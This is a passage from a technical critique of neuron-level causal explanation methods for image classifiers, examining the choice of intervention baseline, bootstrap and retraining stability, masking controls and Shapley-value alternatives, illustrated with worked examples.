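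The algorithm never revises a choice. If a neuron in layer 1 matters only in combination with one in layer 5, the algorithm will probably choose a neuron that has a modest effect alone instead. Ahmad and colleagues' method has a similar problem in the opposite direction, since it starts from the logit.

The joint score multiplies the sum of the neurons' activations by the sum of their gradients, so each neuron's gradient also gets multiplied by the other neurons' activations. As a result, the score isn't a share of the output, as path contributions are. For example, suppose two neurons have activations w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and the probability is 0.1w₁ + 0.2w₂. Scaling both activations up from zero raises the probability by 0.5, but the score is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. One model's reported score was 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

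Wang and colleagues compared their selection with the most active neuron in each layer and with a method adapted from *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), which was developed for a language model. In ViT-B-16, the joint scores were 0.408 for their method, 0.041 for influence patterns and −0.003 for the most active neurons. They acknowledge that this lead is expected, because their method directly maximises the joint score.

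A more independent test was to set the selected neurons to zero and measure the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Most active neurons | Influence patterns | Neuron path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

In ViT-B-16, the method zeroes just 12 of 36,864 neurons per picture, so a loss of 2.4 points is substantial. The method also leads the other two in all four models.

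But the test suits the joint score better than it suits influence patterns. An influence pattern measures the signal that travels from one selected neuron to the next, using the same product of slopes as a path contribution. Zeroing a neuron blocks every route through it, including those that avoid the other selected neurons. The results are therefore good evidence that the joint score finds neurons whose removal matters, but weaker evidence that information flows along a path through those neurons.

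Doubling the selected neurons raised accuracy by 2.0 to 7.3 points. This isn't a usable improvement, because selecting the neurons requires knowing the correct class.

### The baseline replaces the intervention size

Scaling the neurons from zero is also a choice of baseline. To see how much this can matter, take the earlier example of logit = 2a + ReLU(3b − 2), with a = b = 1, and integrate from three different baselines:

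| Baseline for a and b | Logit at the baseline | Change to explain | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Neuron a has a slope of 2 throughout, so its contribution is twice the distance from the baseline. Neuron b has a slope of 3, but only above 2/3, where its ReLU switches on. From a baseline of 0 or 0.5, it contributes 3 × 1/3 = 1. From 0.75, it contributes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, more than a's 0.5. All three accounts are complete, but they rank the neurons differently.

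The contributions are exactly the costs of weakening a and b with kept fractions of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. This is no coincidence. If only one neuron changes, adding up its small effects between two activations gives the difference between the outputs at those activations:

$$\int_{a'}^{a} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\, da = F(a) - F(a').$$

Integration covers every intermediate strength, but its result depends only on the two ends, so it would not reveal a neuron whose effect changes sign with the size of the intervention. With a zero baseline, it would give the same answer as removing the neuron. Penzel and Denzler's expected property gradient magnitude avoids this dependence on the ends by ignoring the signs of the slopes, but then the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

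For a whole classifier, the baseline is usually an image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black for object recognition because it signifies the absence of objects. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that black pixels can be features themselves. The formula for integrated gradients always gives zero credit to a pixel that is as black in the picture as in the baseline, so a black wolf's fur would get almost no credit.

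The baseline can have a large effect in real classifiers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three methods on 500 ImageNet pictures with ResNet18 and measured how well their explanations matched the classifier's behaviour. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture. Each method had a different best baseline.

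Such measures depend on their own baseline, because they usually erase pixels and have to replace them with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, integrated gradients are among the best methods on one common test if zeros replace the erased pixels, but plain gradients do best if uniform noise replaces them.

Sometimes the baseline matters little. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* found that most measures hardly changed when another constant colour replaced a black baseline. But giving each image its own random colour made the explanations about a hundred times less stable in ResNet101, though not in another model. Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis of neuron 13 with grey, white and average-image baselines. They found strong cancellation every time, and the strongest paths were mostly the same. The net contribution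 varied somewhat, as expected, because it is a small difference between two large totals.

One could also average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this as a common way to reduce dependence on any one of them, for example by using random pictures from the training data. But the researcher must then choose a distribution of baselines, and that choice can change the ranking. In the two-neuron example, averaging over baselines spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives 1 for a and about 0.83 for b. If all the baselines lie above 2/3, b always gets one and a half times as much as a.

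Following a straight line from the baseline to the picture is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths also give complete accounts. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats inputs with identical roles equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They offer other sets of axioms that only this method satisfies.

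### A complete account or a direct answer

When neurons interact, integration can assign credit that separate cuts miss. The two redundant neurons in the earlier example have activations of 1 and together contribute min(c + d, 1), so cutting either one alone leaves the logit unchanged, and separate cuts explain none of the contribution. Integration from a zero baseline gives each neuron 0.5. This is a sensible way to share the credit, but it does not mean that removing c would lower the logit by 0.5.

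Liu and colleagues give a similar example with paths. Their small network computes d = a + b − ab, where a neuron c calculates the product. With a = b = 1, the output is 1:

| Path | Contribution | Effect with all other paths present | Effect with no other paths present |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

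Only the contributions add up to the actual output. But blocking the path from a through c would raise the output by 1, twice the size of the path's contribution of −0.5. That contribution is the average of the path's effects in two different situations, and it doesn't equal the effect in either one.

In a trained network, Liu and colleagues found that the contributions of neuron 13's 100 strongest paths closely matched the effects of cutting those paths by switching them to their baseline values. The match held across 3,001 settings of the other neurons in the layer. However, the network is small, and neuron 13 affects the logits roughly linearly.

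Evidence from a larger network is less favourable to integration. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from an Inception network and compared the drop in the class score with several measures of importance. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance but 0.92 for activation times gradient, which needs no integration. They argue that this test artificially favours the simpler measure because removing a single filter resembles taking a gradient. Even so, a researcher who wanted to predict the effect of removing one filter would have done better with the simpler measure.

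Shrikumar and colleagues removed groups of neurons from a network for handwritten digits, choosing the 10% in each layer whose activations were furthest from the baseline. Completeness guarantees the right total only when all the neurons in a layer are removed. For these smaller groups, conductance's prediction errors were within 0.3% of those of a simple gradient method.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, complete and linear methods such as integrated gradients can't be relied on to beat random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a changed input feature without strong additional assumptions. The theorem is about input features, but a hidden neuron is an input to the layers after it, so there is little reason to expect a stronger guarantee for neurons.

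Integration doesn't avoid abnormal states either. Liu and colleagues argue that one large change can push a network outside its normal range, whereas integration adds up small changes. But many of those small changes start from almost black pictures unlike any in the training data, a criticism that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes of straight lines from a zero baseline.

Removal is still the direct test of what happens without a filter. Integration is more useful for deciding which filters to test, especially when strong effects cancel or several neurons share a function. Dhamdhere and colleagues combined the two by removing the filters with the highest conductance until the prediction changed. They had to remove an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters, and more than ten for only 3 of the 100 pictures.

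## Do the same neurons come back with new images or a retrained network?

Ahmad and colleagues used the same pictures and the same trained network in all 1,000 runs. A stricter test would resample the pictures, collect new ones, or retrain the network from different random starting weights. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of path-intervention graphs under any of these conditions. Some arithmetic, a detailed study of language models and related work on image models suggest what one might find.

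### Resampling the pictures

Bootstrap resampling simulates collecting new pictures by reusing the existing ones. One draws 100 pictures at random from a set of 100 wolf pictures, putting each back before the next draw. Some pictures come up two or three times, and about 37 don't come up at all. One then builds the graph from the resampled set and repeats the procedure, typically 100 times or more.

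The usual way to compare two of the resulting graphs is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons that both sets contain by the number that at least one of them contains:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose one run selects neurons 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20, and another selects 2, 5, 9, 14 and 33. Four neurons appear in both sets and six in at least one, so the index is 4/6, or about 0.67. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. The index is stricter than the percentage of each set's neurons that also appear in the other, which is 80% here.

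A Jaccard index also needs a baseline. The published LeNet graphs for the digits 3 and 8 share 15 of the 50 neurons that appear in either graph, an index of 0.30. If two resampled graphs for the digit 3 scored 0.35, they would be barely more alike than the graphs for two different digits. Chance agreement also varies by layer. Two random sets of 3 channels from the 6 in conv1 score 0.37 on average, while two random sets of 50 channels from a layer of 512 score about 0.05.

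A bootstrap would reveal many of the weak selections that the 1,000 runs could not. For example, a neuron with a t of −2.1 on 100 pictures is just beyond the threshold of −1.98. In resampled sets, its t varies around −2.1 with a standard deviation of about 1, so the algorithm selects it about 55% of the time. A neuron would need a t of about −4.3 to be selected in 99% of the resamples. The bootstrap can't distinguish a false positive from a small real effect, but it does show that the evidence is weak in either case.

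Resampling also can't correct for a biased collection. If all 100 wolves are standing in snow, so are the wolves in every resample, and a neuron that responds to snow may come back every time. Only new pictures from a different source would reveal the bias.

### How many pictures are enough?

The number of pictures can change a graph even if the network and the kind of picture stay the same. Suppose that weakening a neuron changes the wolf logit by −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across pictures. With 100 pictures,

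$$z = \frac{-0.01}{0.1/\sqrt{100}} = -1,$$

so the neuron is neutral. With 1,000 pictures and the same average and spread, z is about −3.2 and the neuron is critical. It crosses the threshold of −1.96 at about 384 pictures.

The measured average varies from one set of pictures to another. The table shows the chance that this neuron is critical for a new set. It also shows the approximate Jaccard index between the critical neurons found with two new sets, assuming a layer contained many neurons like this one that varied independently.

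| Pictures | Expected z | Chance of selection | Jaccard index of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.5 | 7% | 0.04 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 17% | 0.09 |
| 400 | −2.0 | 52% | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | −3.2 | 89% | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | −10.0 | nearly 100% | nearly 1 |

With 100 pictures, two runs would share almost nothing, even though the neurons are identical and the network hasn't changed. With 10,000, the runs would agree almost perfectly. But the effect is still only a tenth of its spread, and with that many pictures the test would also detect much smaller effects. A large sample therefore gives a stable graph partly because nearly every neuron whose average effect isn't exactly zero passes the test. This happens whether the test uses each neuron's own spread or a pooled one, since both divide the spread by the square root of the number of pictures. Requiring a minimum effect size, such as 1% of the logit,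 would prevent this.

Ahmad and colleagues built their graphs from part of each validation set but don't give the number of pictures per class. The standard ImageNet validation set has only 50 per class, whereas the standard MNIST test set has about 1,000 per digit. Their timings used 100 pictures per class, so they may have drawn on other pictures too. If they used half of each standard set, the ImageNet graphs would rest on about 25 pictures and the LeNet graphs on about 500. To be selected, an ImageNet neuron would then need an effect about 4.5 times as large, relative to its spread, as a LeNet neuron would. A difference in size between two such graphs therefore isn't good evidence that one network spreads its computation over more neurons than the other.

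### A hundred resamples in language models

The most thorough study of these questions is about language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines circuits, small sets of connections that supposedly carry out one task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were to name the person who receives something in a short story, to choose a verb form that agrees with its noun, and to complete a year so that it is later than a given one.

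To score a connection, they replace its signal with the signal from an altered prompt and measure how much the output changes. They first computed these effects exactly for every connection and prompt in GPT-2 small on the recipient and year tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the mean. With the faster gradient-based approximation that most researchers use, it often exceeded the mean.

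The spread of the exact effects is half their mean, which is modest once one averages over prompts, though Méloux and colleagues call these effects volatile. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error would be 5% of the mean and z would be 20 in absolute value. For the neuron in the table above, by comparison, the spread is ten times the mean. The instability therefore seems more likely to come from the approximation and the cut-off for selecting connections than from the exact effects.

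They then reran the entire approximate procedure on 100 bootstrap datasets, and did the same for newly generated datasets and for paraphrased prompts. These are the average Jaccard indices between circuits:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Recipient | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recipient | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
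| Year | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Year | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The reported averages are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80, but the last one excludes the verb task. Across the five rows with all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. GPT-2 small's perfect score on verbs is less impressive because that circuit has only one connection.

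Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should be reported as stable only if it averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, a standard that only the one-connection circuit meets.

New datasets produced more agreement than resampled ones, which is odd because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size from the same source. In the recipient task, the untuned Llama's circuits failed to reproduce the full model's answer on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15% with new datasets, a gap that sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but the two conditions probably also differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets.

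Circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour are also weak examples of unstable explanations, because they may not have explained much in the first place. The year task is better evidence. Its Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on only 21% of prompts in the bootstrap test, yet the index between two circuits was typically 0.33 or 0.42.

### Changing the average and the noise

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method, for example by combining the scores of different prompts by their median instead of their sum. This left the recipient circuit in GPT-2 small unchanged. In Llama, the old and new circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.385. In the instruction-tuned version, the index was 0.182, meaning the circuits shared 2 of the 11 connections found in either one. On the verb task, the indices for the two Llama models were 0.92 and 0.84. Unlike a sum,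 a median ignores a few prompts with very large effects, so the recipient circuits may depend on such prompts.

In another experiment, they varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Only four appeared in more than 80%, according to the list of frequencies, but the chart's caption gives seven, which fits a threshold of 70%. The selections in the 1,000 runs of Ahmad and colleagues were far more consistent, but only β changed between those runs.

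In the experiment closest to varying β, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent each word in prompts for GPT-2 small, using nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The selected connections changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most relative to its average at an amplitude of about 0.2. The researchers conclude that small and large amounts of noise test different things, and they recommend using a range of amplitudes.

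This is direct evidence that the strength of an intervention can change a circuit, but it doesn't show what β will do in an image classifier. Lowering β shrinks a neuron's own signal by a known share, while stronger noise on the input replaces that signal with a different one, which may be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign.

### What carries over to image classifiers

The sampling argument applies fully here. Ahmad and colleagues average effects over a limited number of images and then apply a cut-off, so any neuron close to the cut-off can change category if they use different images. Their backward search can then pass that change on to the layers below.

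The approximation noise does not carry over to Ahmad and colleagues' method, since they run the network for every intervention. They also select whole neurons, which may come back more reliably than connections. *CircuitSteer* (2026) provides some evidence for this, again from a language model. It built circuits from two random draws of example texts. The connections had an index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, while the nodes, which are learned features here, had indices of 0.86 and 0.62.

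*CircuitSteer* averages the features of each circuit into a direction that one can add to the model's activations to reduce the unwanted behaviour. Although the circuits differed, the directions from the two draws were very similar and reduced the behaviour by almost the same amount. A low Jaccard index therefore doesn't prove that two explanations describe different mechanisms, but it is a reason to be careful about naming particular connections as the cause.

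Effects could vary much more between pictures than between the prompts in these language tasks, because photographs of wolves differ in pose, lighting and background, while the prompts follow a few templates. The variation therefore has to be measured in image classifiers. In the last hidden layer, this requires no interventions, because a neuron's effect is proportional to its activation, so the two have the same spread relative to their means.

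### Evidence from image models

The design of *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) would suit path interventions well. For each of ten ImageNet classes, the paper builds 20 circuits in a vision transformer from different sets of 128 images, then compares all pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index. It repeats this with sets of 8, 16, 32 and 64 images, which separates the effect of sample size from the effect of class. Some connections appear in all 20 circuits for a class, and these core connections differ between classes. Reporting core connections separately from the less reliable ones would be more informative than reporting a single graph.

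Anani and colleagues found high agreement between runs that drew random subsets from one pool of pictures. Even for the ten least stable of their 100 classes, every pair of runs had an index above 0.95. Their method also comes with a mathematical guarantee of stability under a limited number of changes to the picture set. This is more than Ahmad and colleagues offer, but it doesn't show what would happen with entirely new pictures.

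Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) bootstrapped neuron labels in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They resampled the pictures 100 times and recorded which concept best described each neuron each time, using two labelling methods. NetDissect compares a neuron's activation map with regions that people have marked as, say, "dog" or "grass", while CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to judge which concepts fit the pictures. The table gives the average share of resamples in which a neuron received its most common label, and in brackets the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the resamples.

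| Network | NetDissect | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79.2% (2.08) | 66.9% (3.11) |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% (1.34) | 51.2% (5.93) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% (6.99) | 53.7% (5.61) |

The networks and each neuron's response to a given picture stayed the same across resamples, but in ConvNeXt-Base the most common NetDissect label came up in just over a quarter of them. ConvNeXt had looked as stable as the other networks in the 1,000 runs, but those runs used a smaller version and tested which neurons were selected, not how they were labeled.

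Some of the disagreement may be harmless. When given different numbers of pictures, CLIP-Dissect labeled one ResNet50 neuron "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", which could all refer to shop signs. But it labeled another neuron both "python" and "sculpture". These results are about what a neuron means. They don't show whether a causal method would select it again, and a graph can be stable even when the descriptions of its neurons change.

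Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of likely labels instead of the single best one. They add labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers 95 of the 100 resamples. A causal graph could similarly show each neuron's bootstrap frequency. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base with 1,198 candidate concepts, the 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because Yan and colleagues computed the activations once and reused them. Path interventions allow the same saving in the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, a resample may change the targets, and then the algorithm has to measure the effects again. At worst, 100 graphs for one ImageNet class in ResNet18 would take about 58 hours on the graphics card that Ahmad and colleagues used.

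A study can also retrain the explanation tool while leaving the network unchanged. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for the attention heads (components that move information between image regions) that make vision models read text in a picture. It selects these heads using a learned dictionary of features, so it repeats the dictionary training with other random seeds. The selected heads stayed the same in CLIP, and at most one head changed in the image encoders of two larger models, Gemma and Qwen.

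InternVL, another large model, was the exception. Its two selections agreed perfectly in the shallowest selected layer but had an index of only 0.25 in the deepest. It was also the model in which suppressing the selected heads had no effect. The paper takes this to mean that InternVL has no localised circuit. An unstable selection may mean that the selected parts have little effect, though one model is little evidence for a general rule.

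### Neuron 12 in another network

Retraining raises a problem that resampling doesn't, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If neurons 12 and 40 in LeNet's last hidden layer are swapped, along with their biases and all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives the same output for every picture, but a critical neuron that was number 12 is now number 40. The 84 neurons in this layer have about 10¹²⁶ possible orders, and the random starting weights help determine which position learns which feature.

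Comparing the graphs of two networks by neuron number is therefore meaningless. Even if both networks had learned the same features and each had 13 critical neurons in this layer, the two lists would share only about two numbers, by chance, for a Jaccard index of about 0.08.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched neurons between networks by their activations. They trained four copies of a network similar to AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, from different random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. They calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons in the same layer of two networks, using the ImageNet validation images. They then either matched each neuron to the one it correlated with most or paired all the neurons one to one to maximize the sum of the correlations.

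In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, so both networks had learned almost the same filter. The worst were near 0.3, even when several neurons could be matched to the same one. The later convolutional layers had a similar mixture of close matches and neurons with no real counterpart. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, hardly changed the best matches.

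One-to-one matching can exaggerate the differences between networks. Li and colleagues point out that if one network uses six filters to represent faces and the other uses five, the sixth filter has to pair with something almost unrelated, even though both networks represent faces equally well. But differences remain even when researchers compare groups of neurons. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared sets of neurons in networks trained from different starting weights in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), and found that corresponding convolutional layers were less similar than most researchers expected.

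*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) later looked for features shared by very different models, comparing classifiers, image generators and models trained without labels. It kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five closest matches. It typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, colours and parts of objects. For pictures of the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the shared concepts included the person's head and hands as well as the fish.

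Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version to vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. Two neurons counted as a match only if each was the other's closest match. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, ten times as many neurons would give about three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would fall to between a third and a half of its previous value. Untrained networks had very few matches, so the matching procedure alone doesn't create the pattern.

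This could be a problem for causal graphs of large networks, whose critical neurons may often have no counterpart in another network. But Dravid and colleagues matched image generators to other kinds of vision model, and two training runs of one classifier should have more in common than those models do. The study also found that matched neurons respond more selectively than unmatched ones. Nobody has tested whether the critical neurons of a class tend to be matched ones.

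Neurons with matching activations can still affect the output differently. Two neurons might respond almost identically to wolves but have weights of 1 and −0.2 to the wolf logit in their respective networks, so that one is critical and the other distracting. A retraining test should therefore match the neurons on one set of pictures, build each network's graph on another, and check how many critical neurons have a critical counterpart. It should count neurons without a good match separately, because forcing them into pairs would make the graphs look less stable than they are.

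LeNet would be a practical place to start because each graph takes only 23 seconds. Graphs for all ten digits in five retrained networks would take about 20 minutes, and 100 bootstrap graphs for one digit would take about 40. If matched graphs from different networks agreed nearly as well as bootstrap graphs from one network, retraining would add little instability. If they agreed no better than the graphs for 3 and 8, each graph would be specific to one training run and of little use for explaining how LeNet recognises a digit.

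## Do single neurons explain what the classifier does?

A method can select the same neurons every time and still reveal little about the classifier. For example, it could repeatedly select a neuron as critical for "wolf" even though that neuron is equally active on every picture and so doesn't help the classifier tell a wolf from a goose. An explanation is more useful if it correctly predicts how the classifier will treat pictures that weren't used to choose the neurons. Ahmad and colleagues also tested their graphs this way, by masking (switching off) the selected neurons and measuring accuracy on new pictures.

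### Masking critical neurons

For the masking test, Ahmad and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes, the four larger networks, and the part of each validation set not used to build the graphs. In each layer, they ranked the critical neurons by effect size and masked a growing share, starting with those that had the largest effects. Accuracy on the class fell sharply in all four networks before that share reached 20%, most clearly in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

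The critical neurons are a small share of the network. Masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average. Scaling proportionally, masking a fifth would remove at most about 1.5%, and masking a whole graph at most about 7.6%.

This is evidence that the graphs contain something useful. A neuron that passed the significance test by luck would have no systematic effect on new pictures, so at least some of the strongest neurons must have real effects. Together, their effects are also large enough to change the classifier's predictions, which the tests of single neurons couldn't show.

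However, the masking test provides little evidence about the weaker neurons in a graph. Ahmad and colleagues started with the strongest neurons and stopped at half, so they never masked the weaker half on its own, which is probably where most false positives are. In the worst case, where no neuron has any average effect, the significance test would still label 2.5% of a network's neurons critical, about a third of 7.6%. Masking only the weaker half of each graph would show whether those neurons matter.

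It is also unclear what they masked, because they describe masking neurons but ranking "weights (and filters)". Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer adds 3 to every class's logit. Setting it to zero lowers all the logits by 3 and changes no prediction. Cutting only its connection to the wolf logit lowers that logit alone, so the network will misclassify many wolves. If the test cut connections in this layer, accuracy could collapse even when the neurons involved carry no information about wolves.

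### The missing comparisons

Ahmad and colleagues do not report masking random neurons as a control, with the same number masked in each layer. Masking neurons in an early layer affects every later layer, so masking even 1.5% of a network might lower accuracy regardless of which neurons are masked. If masking random neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points and masking the critical neurons lowered it by 60, the choice of neurons would account for about 50 points of the drop.

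The random-masking control would also help account for abnormal activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often cause them. Random masking causes them too, so comparing it with masking the critical neurons removes part of their effect. Some remains because masking strongly active neurons disturbs the later layers more. A stricter control would mask random neurons that are about as active on the class as the critical ones.

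Even if masking the critical neurons lowered accuracy much more than masking random ones, that wouldn't show that the critical neurons are specific to their class. In LeNet, the digits 3 and 8 have the same three critical channels in the first layer. Masking these would probably lower accuracy on both digits, and perhaps on all ten. Ahmad and colleagues report accuracy only for the class whose neurons they masked, so their results don't show whether other classes are affected.

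### When one neuron can stand in for another

Masking also tests only the neurons on the list. If the selection step left out an important neuron, a good result for the others won't reveal the omission.

Redundancy makes this likely. Suppose a class's logit is max(a, b), the larger of two neurons' activations, and both are 1. (A ReLU network can compute this as a + ReLU(b − a).) Removing a leaves b, so the logit stays at 1. Removing b leaves a, with the same result. Removing both lowers the logit to 0. The table compares this with two other ways of combining the neurons:

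| Logit | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| min(a, b) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Testing neurons one at a time gives the right total effect only for the sum. With the maximum, these tests identify no critical neurons, although the logit depends entirely on the two neurons. With the minimum, each neuron has an effect of −1 on its own, but their joint effect is also −1.

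Running the algorithm more times wouldn't help, because if a and b are equal on every picture of the class, it leaves both out every time, whatever the intervention size and whichever pictures it uses. The graph is then perfectly stable but lacks the two neurons that matter most.

Testing pairs of neurons would work in this example, but a layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, and testing them all could still miss three neurons that are redundant together. The number of possible groups doubles with each additional neuron.

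### Averaging over the rest of the network

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, measure what a neuron adds to many different parts of the network instead of only to the complete one. Let N be the set of all neurons and V(S) the network's performance, such as its accuracy, when only the neurons in S work normally. The Shapley value of neuron i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}.$$

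The numerator is the gain from adding neuron i to the set S. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as S, so every size gets the same total weight. Equivalently, one can switch on the neurons one at a time, record how much the performance rises when neuron i is switched on, and average this over all possible orders.

With max(a, b), the neuron added first raises the logit from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5 and neither is overlooked. With min(a, b), the neuron added second raises the logit from 0 to 1, and the values are again 0.5 each. A neuron's Shapley value therefore can't predict the effect of removing only that neuron, which leaves the logit at 1 for max and lowers it to 0 for min.

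Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier. They used half of the 50,000 validation pictures to calculate the values and the other half to test them. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered the accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters didn't change the accuracy.

The masking test of Ahmad and colleagues lacks this kind of control, but this one can't substitute for the missing control because twenty filters are about 0.1% of Inception-v3, while a fifth of a causal graph may be more than 1% of a network.

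Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter by holding its output at its average over the validation pictures, because setting it to zero would have changed the average signal that reaches later layers. Using the average may not always do less damage, however. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing outputs with their averages did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros.

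Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for a single class. They used accuracy on that class as V and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the four classes they show (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing 40 filters made the network much worse at recognising the chosen class but left its overall accuracy intact. The Shapley ranking was more effective than several simpler ones, including a ranking by the effect of removing one filter at a time. Interactions between filters therefore seem to matter in real networks as well as in toy examples.

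Ranking filters by Shapley value also did better than ranking them by conductance, the integration method of Dhamdhere and colleagues. For the carousel class, removing the top 10 filters by conductance left accuracy at 64%, compared with 20% for the top 10 by Shapley value.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Exact values would require measuring every subset of the network, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter and stops sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top group. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters then needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000. Even 10,000 samples per filter would be almost 30 million measurements, whereas removing each filter once takes 2,976. Skipping measurements where so many filters are missing that the network no longer works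 reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

In their preprint, Ahmad and colleagues cite *Neuron Shapley* to say that neuron-importance methods need a lot of computation and are sensitive to correlated neurons. They write that path interventions mitigate both limitations. They are right about the computation, but an algorithm that cuts one neuron's connections at a time would miss both of the perfectly correlated neurons in the max(a, b) example. The published version doesn't repeat the claim.

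### Repairing a classifier

If a distracting neuron lowers the score of the correct class, switching it off might correct some errors. Ahmad and colleagues tried this on ten animal classes in the four ImageNet networks and on all ten digits in LeNet. They masked growing shares of each class's distracting neurons and report that this improved the predictions without retraining.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because Ahmad and colleagues report it only as curves. The vertical axis runs from 0.70 to 1.00 for the ImageNet networks and from 0.86 to 1.00 for LeNet, so the gains can't be much larger than 0.30 and 0.14. These accuracies are "normalized", but Ahmad and colleagues don't specify what they divided by. It is very unlikely to be the intact network's accuracy, because the curves would then start at 1 and any improvement would push them above 1. If they divided by the best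 accuracy reached, a rise from 0.70 to 1.00 could mean an improvement from 56% to 80%, or from 35% to 50%.

A larger problem is that accuracy on one class can rise without the classifier getting better. Adding 100 to the wolf logit on every picture would bring the accuracy on wolves to 100% and make the classifier useless for everything else. Switching off the neurons that lower the wolf logit could have a milder form of this effect, causing more malamutes to be classified as wolves. Ahmad and colleagues report no results for the other classes.

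The masks are also specific to a class, but a new photograph comes without a label. If the network can't distinguish a wolf from a malamute in a picture, the user doesn't know which mask to apply. The user could leave the wolf mask on permanently, but then accuracy on the other classes would matter even more.

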